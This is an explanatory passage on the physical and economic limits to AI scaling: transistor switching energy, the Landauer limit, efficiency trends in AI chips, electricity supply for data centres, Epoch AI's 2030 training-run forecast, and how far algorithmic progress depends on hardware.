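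Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated in 2024 that a network of sites across the United States could support training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030 if the links between them were fast enough. Connecting sites is difficult in practice, as SpaceX found with Colossus 1.

Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site make many updates to its own copy of the model before the sites combine their results. Combining them every hundred updates would cut the 10 trillion bits per second to 100 billion. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested such a method, called DiLoCo, on small language models. Eight groups of chips did as well as a fully synchronised run while communicating 500 times less. However, the copies drift apart while they train separately, so a result for small models does not show how rarely a leading model's sites could communicate without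 harming its quality.

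## Energy: the cost of each operation and the supply of power

A data centre's speed equals the power it draws, in watts, multiplied by the operations it performs per joule. Physics limits the operations per joule, while power stations and grids limit the watts, so the two limits need different remedies. Few places can supply a gigawatt of electricity, which is one reason developers want to train models across several sites.

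### What one switch costs

To switch a transistor, a circuit charges the transistor's gate and wires, which have capacitance C, to the supply voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, so it provides CV² of energy. Half of this energy becomes heat in the circuit's resistance during charging. The other half stays on the gate and wires until the circuit discharges them, which turns it into heat.

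Mamaluy and colleagues calculate a gate capacitance of about 64 attofarads for one of the newest transistors. At 0.7 volts, such a gate holds only 280 electrons, and the energy CV² is 31 attojoules (31 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules). Stray capacitance can raise this to about 50 attojoules. Each new process still lowers the capacitance C a little, but the voltage V has almost stopped falling. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, lower voltage used to provide two thirds of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

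Without that saving, a chip can hold more transistors than it can power. If a process doubles the number of transistors but cuts the energy per switch to only 0.7 of its old value, running all of them at the old speed takes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times the power. With the old power supply, only 71% of the chip can run at that speed. After four such steps the share is 26%, or 7% if the designer also raises the clock speed by 1.4 times at each step. Engineers use the term "dark silicon" for the part that has to stay off or run slowly.

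Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If every transistor switched in every cycle at 30 to 50 attojoules, the chip would draw between 4,400 and 7,300 watts, but its rated power is 700 watts. Only about 10% of the transistors in a typical working circuit switch in any one cycle, so dark silicon doesn't account for all of the difference. But the shortage of power still changes what designers put on a chip. Memory cells are a good use of space because most of them aren't switching at any moment. Specialised circuits that run at different times are also a good use of space, which helps explain why Nvidia could add matrix circuits without removing the general ones.

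### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit always releases some heat. Suppose a single gas molecule in a box stores the bit, with the left half meaning 0 and the right half meaning 1. To reset the bit to 0 without knowing its value, one can remove the partition and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. One molecule in a volume v at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume therefore takes

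∫ (kT/v) dv, from v/2 to v, = kT ln 2

of work. The molecule ends up no hotter than before, so all this energy leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Any other device that erases bits has the same minimum. Reversible computing escapes it by not erasing them.

The H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for one 16-bit floating-point operation, which is 250 million times the Landauer limit. The newer B200 uses 0.4 picojoules, or 140 million times the limit. These ratios greatly overstate the room for improvement, because each operation involves many bits. A simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit integers takes about 300 transistors. A 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many, or 4,800, and a processor also needs circuits that fetch, store and direct the numbers.

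In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu divide the H100's transistor count by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock cycle and get 148,000 transistors per operation. If 10% of them switch, one operation takes about 15,000 switches, each using 48 attojoules, including the energy used in the wires. Each switch uses 17,000 times the Landauer limit, so one operation uses about 250 million times the limit.

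A reliable switch also needs far more energy than the limit of kT ln 2. Heat carries an electron over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT). If E is only kT ln 2, that probability is one half, so the stored bit is worthless. An H100 performs about 5 × 10²⁶ switches a year, so limiting it to a few errors a year would require a barrier of around 60 kT. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical minimum for dependable logic at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. Today's transistors use 75 to 125 times that. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so hardware for them could perhaps operate below 100 kT.

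### How much room conventional chips have left

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu add the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

Here N is the number of switches per operation, Q the energy of one switch, c the capacitance of a wire per unit length, L the length of wire charged per switch, and V the supply voltage. They give each quantity a range that an ideal conventional chip might reach. They use 4-bit operations because these need the least energy. The present values for N and Q come from the H100 calculation and from Mamaluy and colleagues.

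| Quantity | Roughly today | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per 4-bit operation (N) | 900 | 30–3,000 |
| Energy of one switch (Q) | 30–50 aJ | 0.03–1 aJ |
| Wire capacitance per micrometre (c) | 200 aF | 20–200 aF |
| Wire length per switch (L) | 240 nm | 12.5–190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.7 V | 0.1–0.6 V |

If each value is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires 55, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random values from the ranges and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because in many draws either the transistor or the wire energy is far above its middle value. To compare the average with the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, they divided it by 16, since multiplying numbers four times as long takes about 16 times the work. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴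 operations per joule, 207 times as many as the H100 performs. One standard deviation is a factor of about five either way, so the room for improvement over the H100 could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

The gain in efficiency depends heavily on the wires. In its 2022 roadmap, the industry expected their capacitance to stay the same for 15 years, the voltage to fall only to 0.6 volts, and the distance between gates to shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. With those values and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives about 11 times the efficiency of the H100 instead of 207 times. To reach 207 times, engineers would therefore have to do much better than the industry planned, above all on voltage. The voltage could in theory fall to 0.036 volts, but a transistor would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off.

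The estimate also covers only digital chips that erase bits and keep memory separate from arithmetic. Analogue, optical and reversible machines could exceed its limit. But Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. At their limit, a 16-bit operation would take 0.0034 picojoules, while fetching a number from DRAM now takes 80 picojoules. Chips could therefore approach the limit only if moving data also took far less energy.

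Kurzweil's forecasts go well past these limits. He expected the world to add 10³⁵ calculations per second of computing capacity each year by the mid-2040s. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, that capacity would draw 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if each calculation erased just one bit at the Landauer limit, the machines would need about 90 times the world's present electricity supply. His timetable requires reversible computing, which he discussed in his 2005 book, or something equally radical.

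Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues calculate that running an H100 for five years at ten cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, compared with $30,000 for the chip. Even if equally efficient chips were free, the total cost would fall only elevenfold. Price-performance improves that much in six years at its recent growth rate of 49% a year.

### The brain's 20 watts

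The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Whether a chip would need more power to match it depends on the estimate of how many calculations the brain performs. At its rated power, the B200 peaks at 10 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, so matching Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second would take 10 watts, half the brain's power. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ would take 2,000 watts, and the 10¹⁹ he allowed for copying a particular mind would take a megawatt.

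The brain proves that a physical system can have human intelligence without a power station, but not that silicon can do the same. Nerve signals are about 0.1 volts high, the lowest voltage that Ho and colleagues allow, and the brain can use such weak signals partly because its cells work slowly and in enormous numbers. It also stores memories in the connections that do the computing. Engineers would have to copy several of these features at once, and the fact that the features evolved is no guide to how long that will take.

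The energy gap between brains and computers is wider for learning. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years, while running the Colossus 2 data centre at full power for three months would use about 2 billion, roughly 600,000 times as much. But this comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth, and developers can copy a trained model as often as they like.

### How fast efficiency is improving

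Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was rising 40% a year. The most efficient chip at the time was Meta's MTIA, which could perform up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of energy use still gives a rate of about 40% a year.

Actual data centres provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Capacity therefore grew 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so computing per watt rose by about 43% a year, although the same site did not always hold both records. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* implies a lower figure of about 25% a year for 2019 to 2025, when performance grew 2.5 times a year and power doubled each year.

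| What improved | Period | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computers in general | 1946–2000 | 59% |
| Computers in general | after 2000 | 29% |
| Graphics processors, 32-bit arithmetic | about 2008–2023 | 29% |
| Leading AI chips, 16-bit arithmetic | to 2024 | 40% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 25% |
| Record AI data centres | 2024–2026 | 43% |

The first three rows are converted from doubling times that Ho and colleagues quote. Efficiency grew fastest while Dennard scaling lasted, and matrix circuits have since restored part of that growth rate.

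If efficiency improves by 40% a year, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take 16 years, so progress would end around 2038. A 40-fold gain would take until about 2033 and a 1,000-fold gain until 2043. With only the elevenfold gain that the 2022 roadmap implies, progress at this rate would end before 2030. The US Department of Energy has set more ambitious targets of a 100-fold gain in ten years and a 1,000-fold gain in twenty. The ten-year target requires an improvement of 58% a year, and the twenty-year target is at the optimistic end of the range that Ho and colleagues think conventional chips can reach.

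Graphics processors use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to other server parts, network links, cooling and losses in power conversion. More efficient chips need less cooling, but the other equipment has to improve as well.

### When growth meets a fixed supply

If computing grows fourfold a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, power has to grow by 4/1.4, or nearly three times a year. A fixed supply S then lasts

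t = ln(S/P) / ln(4/1.4)

years, where P is the power in use at the start. Epoch AI puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* that the world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 3,265 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023.

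| Growth of computing per year | Growth of power per year | AI takes all US electricity after | AI takes all the world's electricity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 2.9 | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| × 2.5 | × 1.8 | 4.8 years | 8.1 years |

Fourfold growth is close to the trend for the largest training runs, while the computing power of all AI chips sold is currently growing 2.5-fold. The lower row is therefore the better guide to AI as a whole. Neither scenario will happen, because other people need electricity too. But the calculation shows that a larger supply helps little against growth this fast, since doubling it would delay the limit by only eight months at fourfold growth.

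Efficiency gains are also limited. If AI used all the world's electricity, about 100 times what it uses now, and chips reached the 200-fold gain in efficiency, AI computing could grow 20,000-fold. At fourfold growth a year, it would reach that level in about seven years. Once the power supply stopped growing, computing could grow only as fast as efficiency, which is 40% a year at the present rate. Once chips also reached their efficiency limit, computing could not grow at all.

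### The electricity AI can get

The IEA expects AI's power use to grow much more slowly than the table assumes. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), it estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's demand. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the IEA's November outlook raised the projection to about 1,000. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) notes that this figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use* shows another estimate for 2025 of 788 terawatt-hours, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

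Data centres specialising in AI used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The IEA expects their use to triple by 2030, which is growth of only 25% a year. If energy efficiency improves 40% a year, their computing could increase 16-fold in those five years. If their computing instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would increase 98-fold and need about 18 times the electricity. So either the IEA's projection is much too low, or the growth of AI computing is about to slow sharply. The agency says that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth less likely in the next few years, but that it is possible after 2030.

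The energy used for each AI task is falling much faster than the energy for each operation. The IEA says energy per task has dropped at least tenfold a year, through better software as well as hardware. Total energy use has still risen because people now ask for video, long reasoning and work by AI agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

The largest AI data centers have only just reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene with 824. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and cooling typically adds 20 to 40%. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site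 now under construction is in Wisconsin, where Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would be 2.2 times the present record after about 18 months, slower than the recent doubling every ten months. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a total projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts.

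Developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years, but the most recent American power stations of more than three gigawatts took around five. Grid connections are also slow. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect worldwide. Many of these are power plants and batteries, so the queue holds up supply as well as demand. The agency thinks better use of existing lines, and contracts that let the grid operator cut a customer's power at busy times, could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of the waiting projects.

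Some American developers avoid the queue for grid connections by burning natural gas on site. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to supply data centres by 2030, but only about a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so that it can keep running when a generator fails or its load jumps. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up.

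The price of electricity is less of an obstacle. If electricity cost three times as much, the five-year cost of owning and running an H100 would rise from $33,000 to $39,000, or 18%. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and these costs support that view. Developers can afford expensive generators that a steel mill could not. But they can't easily avoid delays, because turbine factories and transmission lines take years to build.

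### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run would be feasible by 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* considered each possible constraint separately:

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
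| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, would probably be possible in 2030, and that power would be the first limit reached. Its power estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and drew 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and training would last three times as long, which together would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or close to 6 gigawatts.

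So far, the power supply for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected AI in the United States to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, and AI worldwide reached that figure at the end of 2025. If the American share was three quarters, as it is in Epoch AI's list of supercomputers, the United States already had over 20 gigawatts by then. The first gigawatt site also opened well before 2030. However, memory chips have become at least as scarce as electricity, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

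Training runs have kept pace too, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. *Power & grid demand*, a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 as the largest run on record, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4 a little over two years earlier, almost exactly fourfold growth a year. The list has no figures for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the true record is probably higher. If compute grew fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

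Epoch AI also assumed that efficiency would improve by only 28% a year. At 40%, chips would be 7.5 times as efficient after six years instead of about 4.4, and the same run would need a little over 3 gigawatts. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, with 20% added for cooling, would supply 2.7 gigawatts. There is therefore likely to be enough power for a run of that size by 2030, if one developer can use nearly all of such a site for seven months. Three more years of growth at the same pace would raise the requirement for a single model to over 70 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres used on average in 2025.

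## Algorithms: how much they add and whether they depend on hardware

A developer short of power or chips can still make progress by using each chip more efficiently or by finding a method that needs fewer operations. Neither requires new hardware, though the size of the gain may depend on how much hardware the developer already has.

### Removing waste

In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that as hardware stops shrinking, engineers should look for speed in software, algorithms and hardware design. Their best-known example is a program that multiplies two large matrices. Leiserson (2018) works through an earlier version in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*.

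Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Every entry of the result takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the full multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The computer, which stays the same throughout, has 18 processor cores and a peak speed of 836 billion operations per second.

| Version of the program | Seconds | Gain over the previous version | Gain over Python |
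|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | – |
| Java | 2,387 | × 8.8 | × 9 |
| C | 1,156 | × 2.1 | × 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | × 6.5 | × 118 |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | × 3.3 | × 385 |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | × 18 | × 6,921 |
| Work divided into blocks | 1.74 | × 1.7 | × 12,100 |

Python is slow because a program called an interpreter has to process each statement every time it runs, whereas a compiler translates C into the processor's instructions once, in advance. The order of the loops matters because the computer stores a matrix row by row and fetches eight neighbouring numbers at a time. The original program reads one matrix down its columns, so it uses only one number from each fetch. Dividing the work into blocks lets the program reuse numbers while they are still in the cache. Computing 4,096 entries of the result as one row takes 16.8 million memory accesses,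 while computing them as a 64 × 64 square takes about 528,000.

Further tuning brought the time below half a second, about 60,000 times as fast as Python, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. Every version does the same 137 billion operations, so the entire gain comes from using the computer better. At its peak speed, the computer would run 128,000 times as fast as the Python program, so further tuning could only about double the speed again.

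Some of the gain also came from hardware that the first program didn't use, since it ran on only one of the 18 cores. AI developers made most of these optimizations long ago, so removing the remaining waste could make large training runs at most about five times as fast. Leiserson and colleagues expect future gains of this kind to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns.

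One of Jaron Lanier's objections to Kurzweil was that software is wasteful. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, the virtual reality pioneer argued that computers get faster exponentially while people hardly get better at programming them. He saw a "reverse Moore's Law", with programs growing slower and more bloated as hardware improved. His laptop had once taken an hour to index his files, but ten years later a far more powerful one took all night. Lanier gave several reasons: larger problems often take disproportionately longer, disks had grown faster than the connections to them, and big programs accumulate old code that programmers have to work around.

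Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that programs respond slowly because users keep asking them to do more. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles every six years (12% growth a year), compared with every year for hardware. He also pointed to speech recognition software, which cost $5,000 in 1985 with a 1,000-word vocabulary and $50 in 2001 with a 100,000-word vocabulary and much better accuracy. But at Kurzweil's own rate, hardware became 65,000 times cheaper in those 16 years, so this example can't show how much of the improvement came from software.

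Both men therefore thought software was improving more slowly than hardware, but they disagreed about whether it was improving fast enough to matter. Lanier's description still fits many ordinary programs. It fits AI less well, because a language model learns its skills in training instead of having them programmed by hand, and researchers have made training much more efficient.

### Finding a better algorithm

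A better algorithm reduces the number of steps a program takes. Suppose a program has to sort n names. A simple method compares every name with every other, which takes about n² steps. Merge sort keeps halving the list until each piece holds one name, then merges the pieces back together in order. The halving takes log₂ n rounds, and merging the pieces from each round takes about n steps, so the total is about n log₂ n steps.

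| Names to sort | n² steps | n log₂ n steps | Advantage of merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | × 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | × 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 30 billion | × 33 million |

Even if a programmer tuned the simple method to run 60,000 times faster, an untuned merge sort would beat it on any list longer than about 1.2 million names. A better algorithm also makes faster hardware more useful. On a computer 100 times as fast, the simple method can sort only 10 times as many names in the same time, while merge sort can go from one million names to about 76 million.

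Improvements in algorithms are common in some fields and absent in others. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Thompson and Sherry, 2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers. About half had improved little or not at all. For problems with a thousand items, 18% of the families had improved faster than hardware, and for much larger problems the share was 30 to 43%. The improvements came in rare, large jumps, unlike the steady gains of Moore's law, and they have become less frequent since the 1970s. Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms are already optimal, so those can't improve further.

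Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared old and new programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once (described in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). Programs from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress in this field over those twenty years.

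### How to measure progress in AI

No formula gives the number of steps a model needs to learn a skill, so researchers measure how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed result. If a new method needs half as much as the old one, its efficiency gain is 2. Ho and colleagues estimated these gains from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

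The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns to compute. If a developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute raised to a small negative power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists published exponents from 0.092 to 0.154. Halving that part of the loss therefore takes about 90 to 1,900 times as much compute.

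Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more text. In their version of the law, the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, even if the actual values stay the same. Since training compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Data on 231 language models gave a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or a 2.7-fold gain each year.

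Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient. Actual compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so better methods supplied 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. In a more careful attribution, Ho and colleagues credit better methods with 5 to 40% of the improvement in performance. However, no pair of models in the data shows an efficiency gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. The effects of better methods and bigger training runs are also hard to separate because the two arrived together.

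### Gains that need a large computer

Gundlach and colleagues could not find the 22,000-fold gain in experiments on small models. They took a modern language model and replaced its components with older ones. Together, the modern components made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Including other studies' estimates for better training text and untested techniques still left the total gain below 100-fold.

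The explanation they propose is that some methods gain more as training runs grow. Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which replaced them, can process all the tokens of a training text at once. In the experiments, a transformer needed an eighth of an LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

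| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | × 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | × 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes | × 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about × 3,360 | |

The second change corrected advice from researchers at OpenAI, who in 2020 had advised developers to spend most of their additional compute on larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. The correction made little difference to small training runs but a large difference to big ones.

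Given these results, part of the progress that Ho and colleagues credited to new methods could have come from the growth of hardware and spending. If developers invented nothing new and trained the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but would not rise at all compared with an earlier transformer. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from algorithms at perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that a doubling every two years would give.

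The weak point is that the estimate for 2023 extends the trend from the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, by about five powers of ten. Anson Ho, the first author of the earlier study, calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but he accepts that scale probably explains much of the measured progress.

### What falling prices show

Progress can also be measured by the price of running models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. For models that offered the best score at their price, this cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year.

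To isolate the effect of algorithms, the study looked at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The study then removed the effect of hardware prices falling by an estimated 30% a year, a factor of 1/0.7 = 1.43. The last column comes from comparing the trend for all models with the trend for downloadable ones.

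| Benchmark | Fall in price per year | From hardware | From algorithms | From competition and other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | × 5.3 | × 1.43 | × 3.2 | × 1.2 |
| Competition mathematics | × 11.7 | × 1.43 | × 3.3 | × 2.5 |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 70% of the fall for science questions and about half for mathematics. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for price-performance hardly changes these shares. The estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for the algorithmic gain in science runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the gain disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues included downloadable models that were poor value. The data for the third benchmark, which tests software engineering, were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

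Much of the threefold gain may also depend on large training runs. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a post on LessWrong, proposes this as the main reason that models of a given quality have become cheaper to run. Developers can also train a small model for much longer than usual. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute for each answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. That is worthwhile for a model with many users, but it shifts the demand for hardware from running the model to training it.

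### Tests at a fixed budget

The cleanest way to separate the effect of methods from that of hardware is to hold the training budget constant. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models with different combinations of published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

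Together, the newest text and recipe gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 12 × 3.7 = 44-fold, about three times as much, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap. The combined rate is slightly faster than the recent growth in price-performance, 1.49 times a year, but the recipes alone improved by only 1.24 times a year. Patel and Han warn that their models were too small to benefit from some of the inventions, and that careful selection of text may matter less for large models.

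A real case gives a similar picture over a longer range of costs. In 2019, training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000. A recent program called nanochat reaches the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this might split up:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better text) = 600

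The split is a rough guess, but under it hardware would account for 28% of the saving on a logarithmic scale. It would also fit the post's claim that, apart from the transformer, learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018.

Other estimates from 2026 are higher, partly because they include more kinds of improvement. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds published figures ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. Ho's own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. That estimate includes better data and post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished text predictor to follow instructions or reason. Few developers publish how much compute post-training uses, so outsiders can't check that part of the estimate well.

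*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods that spread across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of that period, a factor of about 3.5 per year. Individual developers had further advantages. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a broad knowledge test fell 50-fold.

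However, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the best models' performance, having grown nearly 5,000-fold. That factor looks too high. If the starting point is Llama 2, the best early model in the comparison, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a 5,000-fold increase implies 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5, the best late one. This is eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data. But even a 600-fold increase, which would put GPT-4.5 level with Grok 4, is far larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods. Choosing GPT-4.5 also makes compute look more important, because the model was unusually large and inefficient.

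*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest score developers could reach with a given amount of compute for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. The data cover about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models also held for newer ones, so newer methods had raised the score attainable with the same compute very little, but in mathematics the limit kept rising.

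Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, may explain part of that exception. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite an estimate that this change improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. But reasoning models also do far more computation for each answer, so they need more hardware once people start using them.

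### Does hardware come first?

Machine learning researcher Rich Sutton makes the best-known argument that progress in algorithms depends on hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the methods that work best in the long run are general ones that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress then stalls and a simpler method overtakes it as computing gets cheaper. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

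The scaling laws support Sutton's argument, since models improve predictably with compute. The transformer fits his description because its advantage grows with the size of the training run and it can keep thousands of processors busy at once. His argument resembles Moravec's claim that AI advances at the pace of its computers, but adds that this happens because cheap computing changes which methods are worth using.

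Sutton's examples also depended on someone finding a method that could use the hardware, so they don't show that hardware is enough. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that an LSTM trained on a 2023 budget would perform only as well as a modern transformer trained on 1/3,360 of that budget. If hardware price-performance grew 49% a year, it would take about 20 years to make up that difference. Developers who increased training compute fivefold a year could do it in five years, but only by spending enormous sums.

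Some evidence also suggests that models can improve without more training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same amount of training compute and scored much higher on a broad knowledge test. The comparison implies that efficiency rose by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Ho observes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the most likely reason. Some of that data probably came from larger models, so these gains may still depend on someone else's large training run.

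Patel and Han suggest that new methods contributed most by making large amounts of compute usable at all. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and chips can sit idle too long waiting for data. Many inventions since 2019 removed such obstacles, but they show little benefit in small experiments because small models never had these problems. On this view, the effects of hardware and algorithms multiply each other, so it makes little sense to ask which contributed more.

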